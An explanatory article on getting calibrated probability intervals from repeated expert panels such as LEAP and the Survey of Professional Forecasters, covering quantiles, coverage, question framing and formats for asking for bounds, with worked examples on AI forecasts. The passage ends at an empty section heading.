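# Getting calibrated probability intervals from repeated expert panels

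## What panels ask and what makes an interval calibrated

An expert panel is a standing group of specialists who answer forecasting questions in repeated rounds called waves. Central banks, universities and research institutes run such panels to learn what well-informed people expect of inflation, economic growth or a new technology. Many panels ask each member, or panelist, for a range as well as a single best estimate, because the range shows how unsure the panelist is. Judging whether the ranges deserve trust requires comparing many of them with what later happened.

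In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of US work hours generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) will assist in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 18%, meaning the middle answer when all the experts' answers are ordered by size. For comparison, the panelists saw an estimate of 2% for recent use, which the economists who produced it have since revised to a range centred on about 4%.

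### What a 25th and a 75th percentile add

Two panelists can both answer 18% even if one would be astonished by an outcome of 25% and the other would find 50% unsurprising. To tell them apart, the institute also asked each panelist for a 25th and a 75th percentile. The panelist thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the 25th percentile and a 25% chance of exceeding the 75th. The median expert put the 25th percentile at 9% and the 75th at 28%.

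Suppose one panelist had given exactly those three numbers. She would think the true share was equally likely to be below 9%, between 9% and 18%, between 18% and 28%, or above 28%. So she would see an even chance that it lies outside the range from 9% to 28%. A reader used to the margins of error in opinion polls could easily think she was nearly sure the true share was within that range.

If X is the unknown outcome, a panelist's quantile at probability p is the value q for which she believes that P(X ≤ q) = p. A percentile is a quantile with p written as a percentage, so the 25th percentile is the quantile at p = 0.25. A central interval runs between two quantiles, with equal probability below the lower one and above the upper one. The 25th and 75th percentiles bound a 50% interval, and the 10th and 90th bound an 80% interval.

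LEAP's published figures are easy to misread because percentiles can also describe the spread of answers across experts. A quarter of the experts gave a *central* estimate of 9% or less, and a quarter gave one of 30% or more. Those numbers measure disagreement between experts, while the 9% and 28% above describe an individual expert's uncertainty. The two ranges are similar only by coincidence. Murphy and colleagues caution that even the range from 9% to 28% is not an ordinary confidence interval. Each end is the median of a separate set of answers, and the expert at the median of one set may be near the edge of the other.

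### Calibration and its limits

Coverage, or the hit rate, is the share of intervals that contain the outcome. If a panelist gave 50 intervals and 31 contained the outcome, her coverage is 62%. Intervals are calibrated when the observed frequency matches the stated probability, so about 80% of calibrated 80% intervals contain the outcome in the long run. Overprecision means giving intervals that are too narrow for their stated probability. Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals. It depends only on the forecasts, so a reader can measure it on the day the panelist answers, but must wait for the outcomes to measure coverage.

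Good intervals need both. Imagine three forecasters who each give 80% intervals for economic growth on 100 occasions:

- Forecaster A looks up the historical record, finds that growth lay between −2% and 6% about four times in five, and gives that same answer every time. If the future resembles the past, some 80 of the intervals contain the outcome.
- Forecaster B studies current conditions and gives intervals only 3 points wide, which move up and down as the economy does. Again 80 contain the outcome.
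- Forecaster C gives intervals 1 point wide, and 40 contain the outcome.

C is overprecise. A and B are equally well calibrated, but someone planning for next year learns nothing from A that isn't in a table of past growth rates. A forecaster asked for 80% intervals on 100 questions about percentages could even answer "0% to 100%" eighty times and give a tiny interval around an absurd value the other twenty times. His coverage would be exactly 80%, but his answers would be useless. Analysts who reward forecasters therefore use scores that penalise width as well as misses.

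Correct coverage can also hide bias in one direction. With calibrated 25th and 75th percentiles, about a quarter of outcomes should fall below the interval, half inside it and a quarter above it. If half of the outcomes fell inside a panelist's 50% intervals and the other half above, her coverage would be exactly right even though she had repeatedly underestimated the quantity. That would be a serious fault for a question about the speed of a technology.

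A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a panelist is calibrated. If AI assists 35% of US work hours in 2030, the imagined panelist with the range from 9% to 28% has missed, but she gave a one in four chance to something above 28% and expected half of such intervals to miss. If the figure is 20%, she has a hit, but so would someone who had answered "1% to 90%". Suppose we are unsure whether a panelist's 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time or only 40%. A hit is twice as likely if the true rate is 80%, and a miss is three times as likely if it is 40%. Either result should change our opinion of the panelist a little, though hardly at all if that opinion was already firm.

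Ten outcomes are still too few to reliably distinguish a calibrated panelist from an overconfident one. A perfectly calibrated panelist will score six hits or fewer out of ten on her 80% intervals about 12% of the time by chance. A panelist whose 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time will score eight or more about 17% of the time. With 100 outcomes, the two are much easier to distinguish, because the calibrated panelist will nearly always score between 72 and 88 hits and the other will seldom score above 70.

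That arithmetic assumes that the outcomes are independent, and in a panel they often are not. When several hundred experts answer the same question about 2030, they give several hundred intervals, but there is only one outcome to test them against. If use of AI at work takes off in a way few of them foresaw, most of their intervals will miss together. Adding questions therefore improves a test of calibration much more than adding panelists does, though questions about related things (AI at work, AI investment, AI's use of electricity) add less than the same number of unrelated questions would.

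### Four standing panels

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters is the oldest panel considered here. It began in 1968 under the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990 (Philadelphia Fed, *Survey of Professional Forecasters*). Its panelists forecast the economy as part of their jobs (Philadelphia Fed, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The European Central Bank has run a survey of the same name for the euro area since January 1999. The ECB's *Background on the survey of professional forecasters* describes its respondents as experts employed by financial institutions and other organizations, such as economic research institutes.

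The third panel consists of people who run company finances and forecast the national economy only as a sideline. Duke University's business school started it in 1996 and has run it with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta since 2020, according to the Richmond Fed's *About the Survey*. LEAP, which began in June 2025, is by far the youngest panel.

| Panel | Start | Who answers | How often | Horizons | Form of the answer |
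|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1968 | Professional forecasters of the US economy | Quarterly | Current quarter and the next four; current and next calendar year, with two further years for some variables; ten-year averages | Point forecasts; for growth, inflation and unemployment also percentages assigned to ranges |
| ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters | January 1999 | Experts at financial and non-financial institutions | Quarterly | Current calendar year and the next two; one and two years after the latest data; a longer term | Point forecasts and probability distributions |
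| CFO Survey (Duke, with the Richmond Fed and Atlanta Fed) | 1996 | Chief financial officers and others who make financial decisions, now in US firms only | Quarterly | Mainly the year ahead | Best guess, with a "worst case" and a "best case" in the 2018 wording |
| LEAP | June 2025 | AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public | About monthly | Fixed dates, from the end of 2025 to 2040 and later | Mostly 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles; probabilities for yes-or-no events |

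The Philadelphia row takes its horizons and answer forms from the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021), and the CFO row takes its wording from questionnaire results published by Duke University (2018). The executives still report their uncertainty in some form. For the third quarter of 2026, the Richmond Fed's *Data & Results* page lists a mean forecast of 1.9% growth over the next four quarters, from 469 firms, and a 10.7% probability of negative growth.

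The last column of the table matters most for calibration. LEAP asks panelists for the value at a given probability, such as their 25th percentile, while the two central-bank surveys ask for the probability of a given range, such as growth between 1% and 2%. These ranges are called bins, and a full set of percentages over them is a density forecast. An analyst can convert one form into the other. Suppose a panelist puts 10% on growth below zero, 15% on growth between 0% and 1%, 30% on 1% to 2%, 30% on 2% to 3%, and the remaining 15% on anything higher. She has put a total of 25% on growth below 1%, so 1% is her 25th percentile. Her 75th percentile is somewhere between 2% and 3%. To place it at 2.7%, the analyst has to assume, without her having said so, that she spreads her probability evenly within that bin.

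Each LEAP wave has five or six forecasting questions, with background data and a rule, written in advance, for deciding the true answer. Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and to about 1,400 members of the public. The waves were planned as monthly but have taken a little longer, with the eighth closing in May 2026, about eleven months after the launch.

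### What a standing panel gains, and what it costs

A one-off survey is cheaper than a repeated panel and may be enough for a snapshot of opinion, but it cannot show who changed their minds. When two separate surveys give different averages, people may have changed their views, or different people may have answered. The CFO survey had this problem until 2020 because its organisers drew a fresh cross-section of executives each time. *Introducing The CFO Survey* (Graham, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the move to a panel in which the same business leaders take part every quarter. Although the survey dates from 1996, the same panel can therefore be followed only from 2020.

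LEAP has already produced one comparison that needs a panel. In its first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are level 7 and the rise of humans is level 10. It repeated the question nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in this group, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered twice, newcomers cannot explain the rise. Linking each person's answers also shows individual changes that the averages hide. 15% of participants went up by more than a point, 11% went down by more than a point, and the rest changed by a point or less.

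The other gain is a track record, which matters more for calibration. The Philadelphia Fed publishes each panelist's forecasts under a confidential number that stays the same across surveys, so an outsider can collect one anonymous forecaster's answers over many years and count how often they were right. LEAP's record has barely begun. Murphy and colleagues mix questions that resolve within months with questions about 2030 and 2040, and plan to examine whether people who do well on the near-term questions hold distinctive views on the long-term ones. This is a sensible use of a panel, but it depends on skill over six months carrying over to fifteen years, and nobody will know whether it does for a long time.

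Repeating a panel also has drawbacks. Some experts drop out. The number who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. Those who stay can tire. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, presumably because few busy people would keep that up for nothing. Panelists may also start to copy last quarter's answer with a small adjustment, or give every interval a standard width. LEAP's panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute reports the results, and they will see how accurate they were as questions resolve. This feedback may make them better calibrated, but it may also draw their answers together, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

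Even a long record has breaks. The Philadelphia Fed suspects that in the surveys before 1990 one identification number may sometimes stand for two different forecasters, because some numbers vanish from the data for many quarters and then return. Until 1981 the probability question about output concerned growth before adjustment for inflation, with 15 bins. The organisers then switched to inflation-adjusted growth and six bins, and moved to ten bins in 1992 and eleven in 2009. Anyone who wants to test the panel's density forecasts over half a century first has to combine the data from these different versions of the question, and the Philadelphia Fed warns that the data are "very tricky to work with".

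## Choosing the central number and the forecast date

Before asking for a range, a panel's organisers have to decide what the middle number means and which date it refers to. LEAP asks for the 50th percentile, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The CFO survey's 2018 questionnaire asked for a "best guess", which a finance chief might take to mean the 50th percentile, the most likely value, or the average of all possible values weighted by their probability. These three numbers are usually close together for economic growth over the next year, but they can differ by a factor of almost five for investment in a new technology.

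### Median, mean and most likely value

Take an invented panelist who forecasts global private investment in AI in 2030. Her 25th percentile is $130 billion, her median is $260 billion and her 75th percentile is $520 billion. Each number is double the one before, so she thinks investment is as likely to exceed twice her median as to fall short of half of it. A lognormal distribution has this property: the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal bell curve. The quartiles of a normal curve lie 0.674 standard deviations from its middle, so the standard deviation of her logarithm is σ = ln 2 / 0.674, or about 1.03. Her three central numbers are then:

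- median: $260 billion
- mean: 260 × exp(σ²/2), or about $441 billion
- most likely value (the mode): 260 × exp(−σ²), or about $90 billion

Her median is $260 billion, which means she sees an even chance that investment will exceed that amount. The mean is the average she would expect if 2030 could happen many times over. A few enormous possible outcomes pull it up, so she sees only a 30% chance that investment will exceed it. The mode, where her distribution peaks, is $90 billion. Murphy and colleagues put investment in 2024 at $130 billion, so if the organisers asked for the most likely value, she would honestly forecast a fall, even though she sees a 75% chance that investment will be above its 2024 level.

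The penalty for errors should match the number requested. Suppose the organisers penalise her by the absolute error, meaning the distance between her answer and the outcome, and she is considering an answer of 300. Lowering it by 1 saves her 1 if the outcome is below 300 and costs her 1 if it is above. She thinks an outcome below 300 is the likelier of the two, so she should go lower, and keep going until the chances balance at her median. Under squared error, her expected penalty for an answer *a* is

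variance + (mean − *a*)²

An expert scored by squared error does best by giving her mean, because her answer can't change the variance part of her expected error. If organisers ask for a median but score it by squared error, an expert whose median is 260 and whose mean is 441 has an incentive to answer 441. To reward the mode, organisers would have to pay a prize only for answers within a very narrow margin of the outcome.

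The mean also depends heavily on how the panelist would spread the quarter of her probability that lies above $520 billion, which she never specified. If investment can't be negative, her three quartiles imply a mean of at least (0 + 130 + 260 + 520) / 4, or about $228 billion, but they set no maximum. The figure of $441 billion comes partly from the lognormal curve that the analyst chose. For comparison, the median experts in LEAP gave quartiles of $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. One person with those beliefs would have the same median as the invented panelist but a lognormal mean of only about $315 billion, because those quartiles are closer together.

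There is good reason to ask for medians when a quantity could turn out many times larger than expected. The mean is still useful for totals, because the expected total for ten countries is the sum of their ten expected values, which isn't generally true of medians. Someone budgeting for a cost that rises in proportion to investment also needs the mean.

### Which number forecasters give

The Philadelphia Fed's panelists give both a point forecast and a density forecast, so an outsider can check which central number their point forecasts resemble. The check is approximate because panelists assign percentages to bins, which locates the median only to within a bin. If that bin runs from 1% to 2%, a point forecast of 1.7% is consistent with the median, but 2.4% is not.

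*Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examines forecasts of output growth and inflation. Most point predictions were quite close to the middle of the forecaster's own distribution, whether measured by the mean, median or mode. When the two differed, forecasters tended to give a more favourable view of the economy in their point predictions than in their distributions, which for output means predicting faster growth.

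The comparison shows that an analyst shouldn't build an interval around a point forecast by assuming that half the probability lies on each side. It can't establish which of the two answers is the better forecast, since the point forecast may be too optimistic or the probabilities too pessimistic. Two forecasters with identical beliefs may also report different point forecasts if one reports the mean and the other the median. A survey that asks for the 50th percentile removes that ambiguity if panelists follow the instruction.

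### A fixed date or a constant horizon

If panelists forecast the end of 2030 in every wave, the forecast horizon shrinks from one wave to the next. Asking about the next four quarters instead keeps the horizon constant by moving the date. The Philadelphia Fed asks both kinds of question, but most of its density forecasts are for calendar years.

Fixed dates make changes of mind easy to see because every wave concerns the same quantity, as when LEAP's experts raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040. The drawback is that intervals should narrow over time even if panelists gain no insight, so readers could mistake the narrowing for growing confidence. The end of 2030 was five and a half years away in mid-2025 and will be two and a half years away in mid-2028. For a quantity that drifts at random, uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so a well-calibrated panelist's interval should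 shrink by about a third between those dates.

With a constant horizon, where every forecast looks the same distance ahead, a change in interval width means a change in confidence. New outcomes also arrive at a steady rate, which helps in testing calibration. But a forecast may rise only because its target date is later, and the outcomes overlap. One-year forecasts made in successive quarters share three of their four quarters, so four of them provide much less evidence than forecasts for four separate years would.

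An analyst can estimate a forecast for the year ahead from forecasts for calendar years. Suppose it is the third quarter of 2026 and she wants a distribution for growth over the following year. A panelist has given one density forecast for 2026 and another for 2027. She can mix them, with weight *w* on the first and 1 − *w* on the second. If the panelist put 60% on growth between 2% and 3% in 2026 and 30% on the same range in 2027, equal weights give 45%. The hard part is choosing *w*. A simple rule would set it to the share of the target year that falls in 2026.

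Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2024), in *From Fixed‐Event to Fixed‐Horizon Density Forecasts*, choose the weights to make the combined distribution calibrated. They use the probability integral transform, which gives the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. If the distributions are calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a tenth of outcomes in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. The analyst chooses the weights that bring the percentiles of past outcomes closest to that even spread.

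Ganics and colleagues report that the resulting density forecasts are competitive. In an earlier working paper, they wrote that the changing horizon was partly why the original densities were little used and why there was no consensus about their quality. The method needs a long series of outcomes, which is available for the Philadelphia panel but not for LEAP. Good calibration after the conversion is also weak evidence of the panelists' own calibration, since the analyst chose the weights to make the converted forecasts well calibrated.

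### "How likely by 2040?" or "When will it be 50% likely?"

When the uncertain quantity is a date, the organisers must also choose whether to name years and ask for probabilities, or name probabilities and ask for years. If a panelist's beliefs are consistent, her answers to both questions should lie on a single curve showing how the probability of the event rises over time. For example, if she gives the event a 50% chance of happening within 40 years, she should also answer "in 40 years" when asked when the probability reaches 50%.

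Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, have repeatedly tested this on AI researchers. In their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), half the respondents, chosen at random, were given a "fixed years" framing and estimated the chance that an AI task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half were given a "fixed probabilities" framing and estimated the number of years until the chance was 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the longest period in the fixed-years framing was 40 years instead of 50.

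In the 2016 survey, the answers differed greatly depending on whether the question fixed the probability or the date. According to AI Impacts' summary, researchers asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the two groups had the same beliefs and answered consistently, the second median would have been 50%, because anyone whose 50% date is within 40 years must also give at least a 50% chance by then. The groups were randomly assigned, so a real difference of opinion between them is unlikely to explain the gap.

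The fixed-probabilities framing may produce earlier dates because it assumes the chance will eventually reach 90%. A researcher who thinks the technology might never arrive has no natural way to say so, but if the question fixes the years instead, she can give low percentages for all of them. Respondents may also treat the listed years as a hint about what the organisers consider plausible.

The published headline figures don't show this disagreement. Based on responses from 352 researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) points out that these figures combine the two framings. They would have been different if more of the researchers had received one framing than the other.

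Framing can affect whether opinion seems to have changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 49 researchers who took part in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant among those asked for probabilities at fixed years (p = 0.03), but there was no sign of one among those asked for years at fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). With only 49 people divided between the two framings, this is weak evidence that forecasts change differently over time under each framing, but it is a better reason to distrust the 14-year shift.

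Changing the description of the event had a larger effect than either framing. The 2016 survey also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, 77 years longer than for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2023 survey the gap was still 69 years. Respondents may picture a benchmark when they read "task" and a whole working day, with colleagues and customers, when they read "occupation". An interval for either date leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the event's description, which is much larger than most panelists' ranges.

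LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, allows a rougher check. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of human work, that a model completes with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be at the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the figure would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert, asked when it would reach eight hours, gave a 50% chance of 2030 or earlier, and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of 2028 or earlier.

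These answers don't contradict each other, since panelists may expect progress to slow, and the two medians may come from different people. But someone who saw only the answer for 2026 would have a very different impression of the panel's expectations from someone who saw only the answer "2030". Questions about named years are also more practical for testing calibration. Anyone can check on 1 January 2031 whether something happened by the end of 2030, but a forecast of the year in which it happens may stay open indefinitely.

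### When the event may never happen

Unlike most quantities in economic surveys, the date of an event may have no value, because the event may never happen. If a panelist gives even a 1% chance to "never", the mean of her date is infinite, because "never" counts as an infinite wait. Her median is still an ordinary year if she thinks the event will more likely than not happen eventually. But if she gives "never" a 20% chance, her forecast has no 90th percentile, so her 80% interval has a lower bound but no upper one.

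Organisers can avoid the problem by first asking whether the event will happen by some distant date and then, if so, when. LEAP did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any kind of intellectual work as well as people can. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would come before 2100. If it did, the median expert's median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

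Suppose one person gave exactly those answers. For any year *t* before 2100,

P(AGI by *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by *t*, if it comes before 2100)

Her probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her overall median comes later, when the second factor reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. If she spreads her probability evenly between the years she named, her quartiles change as follows:

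| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI comes before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Overall | about 2042 | about 2057 | about 2091 |

The median moves by about seven years, but the 50% interval grows from 26 years to 49. A reader who ignores the "if" will think she is nearly twice as certain as she is. Applying the same calculation to the panel's medians, 80% and 2050, doesn't give its overall median, because they come from two separate sets of answers. An analyst would have to do the calculation for each expert first and then take the median of the results.

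The exact wording also complicates the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would *agree* before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which that would happen. Panelists might agree years after AGI arrives, or before it does. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the institute's summary instead describes the forecast year as the first in which a commercial system beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The summary's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI but omits the condition that it comes before 2100.

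### Forecasting what other panelists will say

LEAP's first wave included another question about panelists' future opinions, and the institute misreported the answers. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In the original version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

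Readers objected that a share of panelists isn't a probability. One expert might be sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will choose it, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both can reasonably answer 30%, though the first has given no probability of rapid progress. The institute scored this question by squared error, so the second expert's best answer is her mean, 30%. Under absolute error, it would have been her median, zero.

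The expert's answer can differ from her probability even when her arithmetic is correct. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of panelists to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her mean forecast of the share who choose "rapid" is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%, or 28%. This equals her probability of rapid progress only if she expects the two kinds of mistake to cancel out or expects the panel to make none.

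A second objection concerned the words "best match". Panelists had to choose from three scenarios and couldn't answer "none of these". Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have to assign her votes among the three, so a vote for "slow" isn't a forecast that everything in that scenario will come true.

The institute sensibly asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts against them. Critics suggested asking each expert for both her own probability of each scenario and the share of the panel she would expect to choose it if it came true. This would show what the expert believes and still give the institute a forecast it can score, but it would make the survey longer.

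By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper and its public summary. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The new wording matches the question, but the answers may still mix probabilities with the shares the institute wanted. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others made the same mistake.

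## Asking for lower and upper bounds

If a panel's organisers simply ask people for a low and a high value, with 90% confidence that the truth lies between them, the ranges are usually much too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews experiments in which the truth typically fell inside such ranges only 30% to 60% of the time. The same person may give a wider or narrower range depending on the wording, so psychologists have tried other ways of asking.

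### Five ways to ask

Suppose the question is what percentage of new cars sold in a country in 2030 will be electric. A panelist might see any of these requests:

- One range at a stated confidence: "Give a low and a high value so that you are 80% sure the true figure will lie between them."
- Each bound separately: "Give a value low enough that you are 90% sure the true figure will be above it." Then, on a new screen: "Give a value high enough that you are 90% sure the true figure will be below it."
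- Three quantiles: "Give your 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles." LEAP uses this format with the 25th, 50th and 75th.
- Percentages over bins: "How likely is a figure between 0% and 10%? Between 10% and 20%?" The questions continue up to 100%, and her answers must add up to 100.
- Four steps: "Realistically, what is the lowest the figure could be? What is the highest? What is your best guess? How confident are you that the true figure will lie between your lowest and highest values?"

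The formats differ in whether they show how much probability a panelist puts below her range and how much above. If she gives one 80% range, she may put 5% below it and 15% above, but her answer won't show this. If she sets each bound at 90% confidence, she puts 10% on each side. In the four-step format she chooses the range's total probability herself, and the split outside it remains unknown. With bins she gives no bounds, so the analyst has to work them out from her percentages.

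### One bound at a time

In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared asking people for a single 80% range with asking for two separate bounds, each at 90% confidence. A consistent person should give much the same answer to both requests, since leaving out 10% at each end leaves 80% in the middle. But *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that people were more overconfident when they gave the single range. The improvement from asking for separate bounds was modest. Soll and Klayman suggested that people draw on more evidence when they consider each bound in turn, because they think of reasons why the figure might be low and then have to start again and think of reasons why it might be high.

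Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked one group for both ends of a range, a second group for only the lower end and a third for only the upper end. The gap between the second group's lower bounds and the third group's upper bounds was wider than the ranges given by the first group. A panel could copy this design, but it would then have no complete interval from any panelist and could not measure anyone's coverage. Putting the two bounds on separate screens takes almost no extra effort and keeps the individual intervals.

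### Judging a range that someone else has chosen

Peter Juslin and colleagues gave people a range and asked how likely it was to contain the truth. People were less overconfident on this task than when they were asked to produce a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth.

This could happen even to a sensible person. Suppose she judges by recalling similar cases, and five come to mind. If those five are a random sample, the range from the lowest to the highest will contain, on average, (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or two thirds, of all such cases. If she offers that range as 90% certain, she will be overprecise, because a sample of five usually misses the rare extreme cases. If someone instead asks her what share of cases lies between 20 and 40, and she answers with the share among her five, her answer may be too high or too low, but it will be right on average.

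The calculation depends on someone else having chosen the range. If a panelist builds a range from her five cases and then uses the same five to judge how likely it is to contain the truth, all five will lie inside and she will be too confident. This is a reason to expect less from the four-step format, where panelists rate their own ranges. But if organisers supply the range, panelists may take "between 20 and 40" as a hint about the answer.

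Bins reduce that problem if they cover every possible value. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the full range of possible outcomes into intervals and asked people for the probability of each one. This gave less overprecise intervals than asking directly for a 90% range, across different range widths and bin sizes. People who had used the bins also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals, which would help a standing panel if the effect lasted from one wave to the next.

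Bins can easily cover every possible value of a percentage, which must lie between 0 and 100, but global investment in AI has no fixed upper limit, so its top bin has to be open-ended, such as "$1 trillion or more". If a panelist puts 15% in that bin, her 90th percentile is above $1 trillion, but her answers don't show how far above. Organisers who use bins for a fast-growing technology should start the top bin at a very high value, or ask a follow-up question of anyone who puts more than a few percent in it.

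*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computerised method in which people make a series of choices instead of estimating values directly, and the program builds a range from the values those choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments comparing it with eight formats that ask for numbers, the method greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses. One task was a forecast, which makes the result more relevant to panels than a test of general knowledge would be. To use the method, a panel would need special software and probably more of each expert's time.

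These results support a view quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a statistics blog discussion. A correspondent called overconfident ranges a psychological problem that no mathematical method would fix consistently, but thought that "some psychological manipulations might help a lot".

### The four-step format

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-step format on specialists. In two studies, with 21 and 24 participants, epidemiologists and public health experts predicted infectious disease rates. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted marine invertebrate populations. Across the three studies combined, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall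 was 3.5 to 20.3 points, so long-run coverage could plausibly be between about 60% and 77%.

This was much better than in earlier studies, but those had used different people and different questions. The second and third studies allow a fairer comparison because they also used a three-point format, which asked for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess at a confidence level chosen by the researchers. Overconfidence was 0.61 standard deviations lower with four steps (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the improvement could be anything from negligible to very large.

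#### Rescaling to 80%

Because each expert chooses her own confidence level, an analyst has to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose a panelist's best guess is 50, her range is 40 to 65 and her confidence is 60%. The usual method stretches each side of the range in proportion. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper bounds, C is her confidence and S is the level the analyst wants, then:

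- new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C
- new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here S/C is 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower side grows from 10 to 13.3 and the upper side from 15 to 20, so the new range is about 36.7 to 70.

The method assumes that the distance from the best guess to each bound is proportional to the interval's probability. If that were true, her 100% interval would be 33.3 to 75, and she would have to consider 76 impossible. Few people's beliefs have such a sharp cutoff. If her beliefs followed a bell curve with a wider right half, both distances would have to be multiplied by 1.52, giving a range of about 34.8 to 72.8. The proportional range of 36.7 to 70 would contain only about 74% of that curve, so a perfectly calibrated panelist with those beliefs would seem overconfident by six points because of how the analyst scaled her interval.

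Stretching can also produce impossible values. A best guess of 10%, a range of 3% to 30% and a confidence of 50% give a new lower bound of −1.2%. Since the panelist never said how she would divide the probability outside her range, the analyst can't treat the new bounds as her 10th and 90th percentiles. As a simple precaution, the analyst can show her the rescaled range and let her change it.

#### Does the order matter?

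Several formal procedures for questioning experts ask for the bounds before the best guess. The idea is that someone who starts with a best guess will stay too close to it when she sets the bounds. Mandel and colleagues tested this with adults from the United States and Canada in three online experiments. Each participant answered 18 questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head. One group gave the best guess first and the other gave it last. After rescaling, their 80% intervals had this coverage:

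| Experiment | Participants | Best guess first | Best guess last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 1b | 217 | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 154 | 60.5% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between the two orders was statistically significant. The order didn't significantly affect the width of the ranges or participants' confidence in them either, and it significantly affected the accuracy of the best guess in only one of nine tests. Earlier evidence was mixed. Block and Harper (1991) found that writing down a best guess first improved calibration, while Soll and Klayman found that the position of the median made no difference. Organisers can reasonably choose whichever order their panelists find easier.

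The rescaling explains little of the low coverage in these experiments. Participants' average confidence was about 74%, so a typical range needed only a small stretch to reach 80%. If a calibrated person's beliefs followed a bell curve, her coverage after that stretch would be about 78%, far above the 62% to 67% that Mandel and colleagues found overall. The wording of the last step may have contributed. Participants rated how confident they were that their range "could capture the true value", and a person can be sure that a range *could* contain the truth while doubting that it does.

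In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of estimates were unusable because they were incomplete or contradictory, for example with a best guess outside the range. In the third, the researchers reminded participants that the lowest value should be below the best guess and the highest above it. The share of usable sets rose from 75% to 89%, although the researchers had also moved the task to the start of the survey and added a stricter attention test. A panel's online form can check for contradictions as panelists type.

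### What expertise adds

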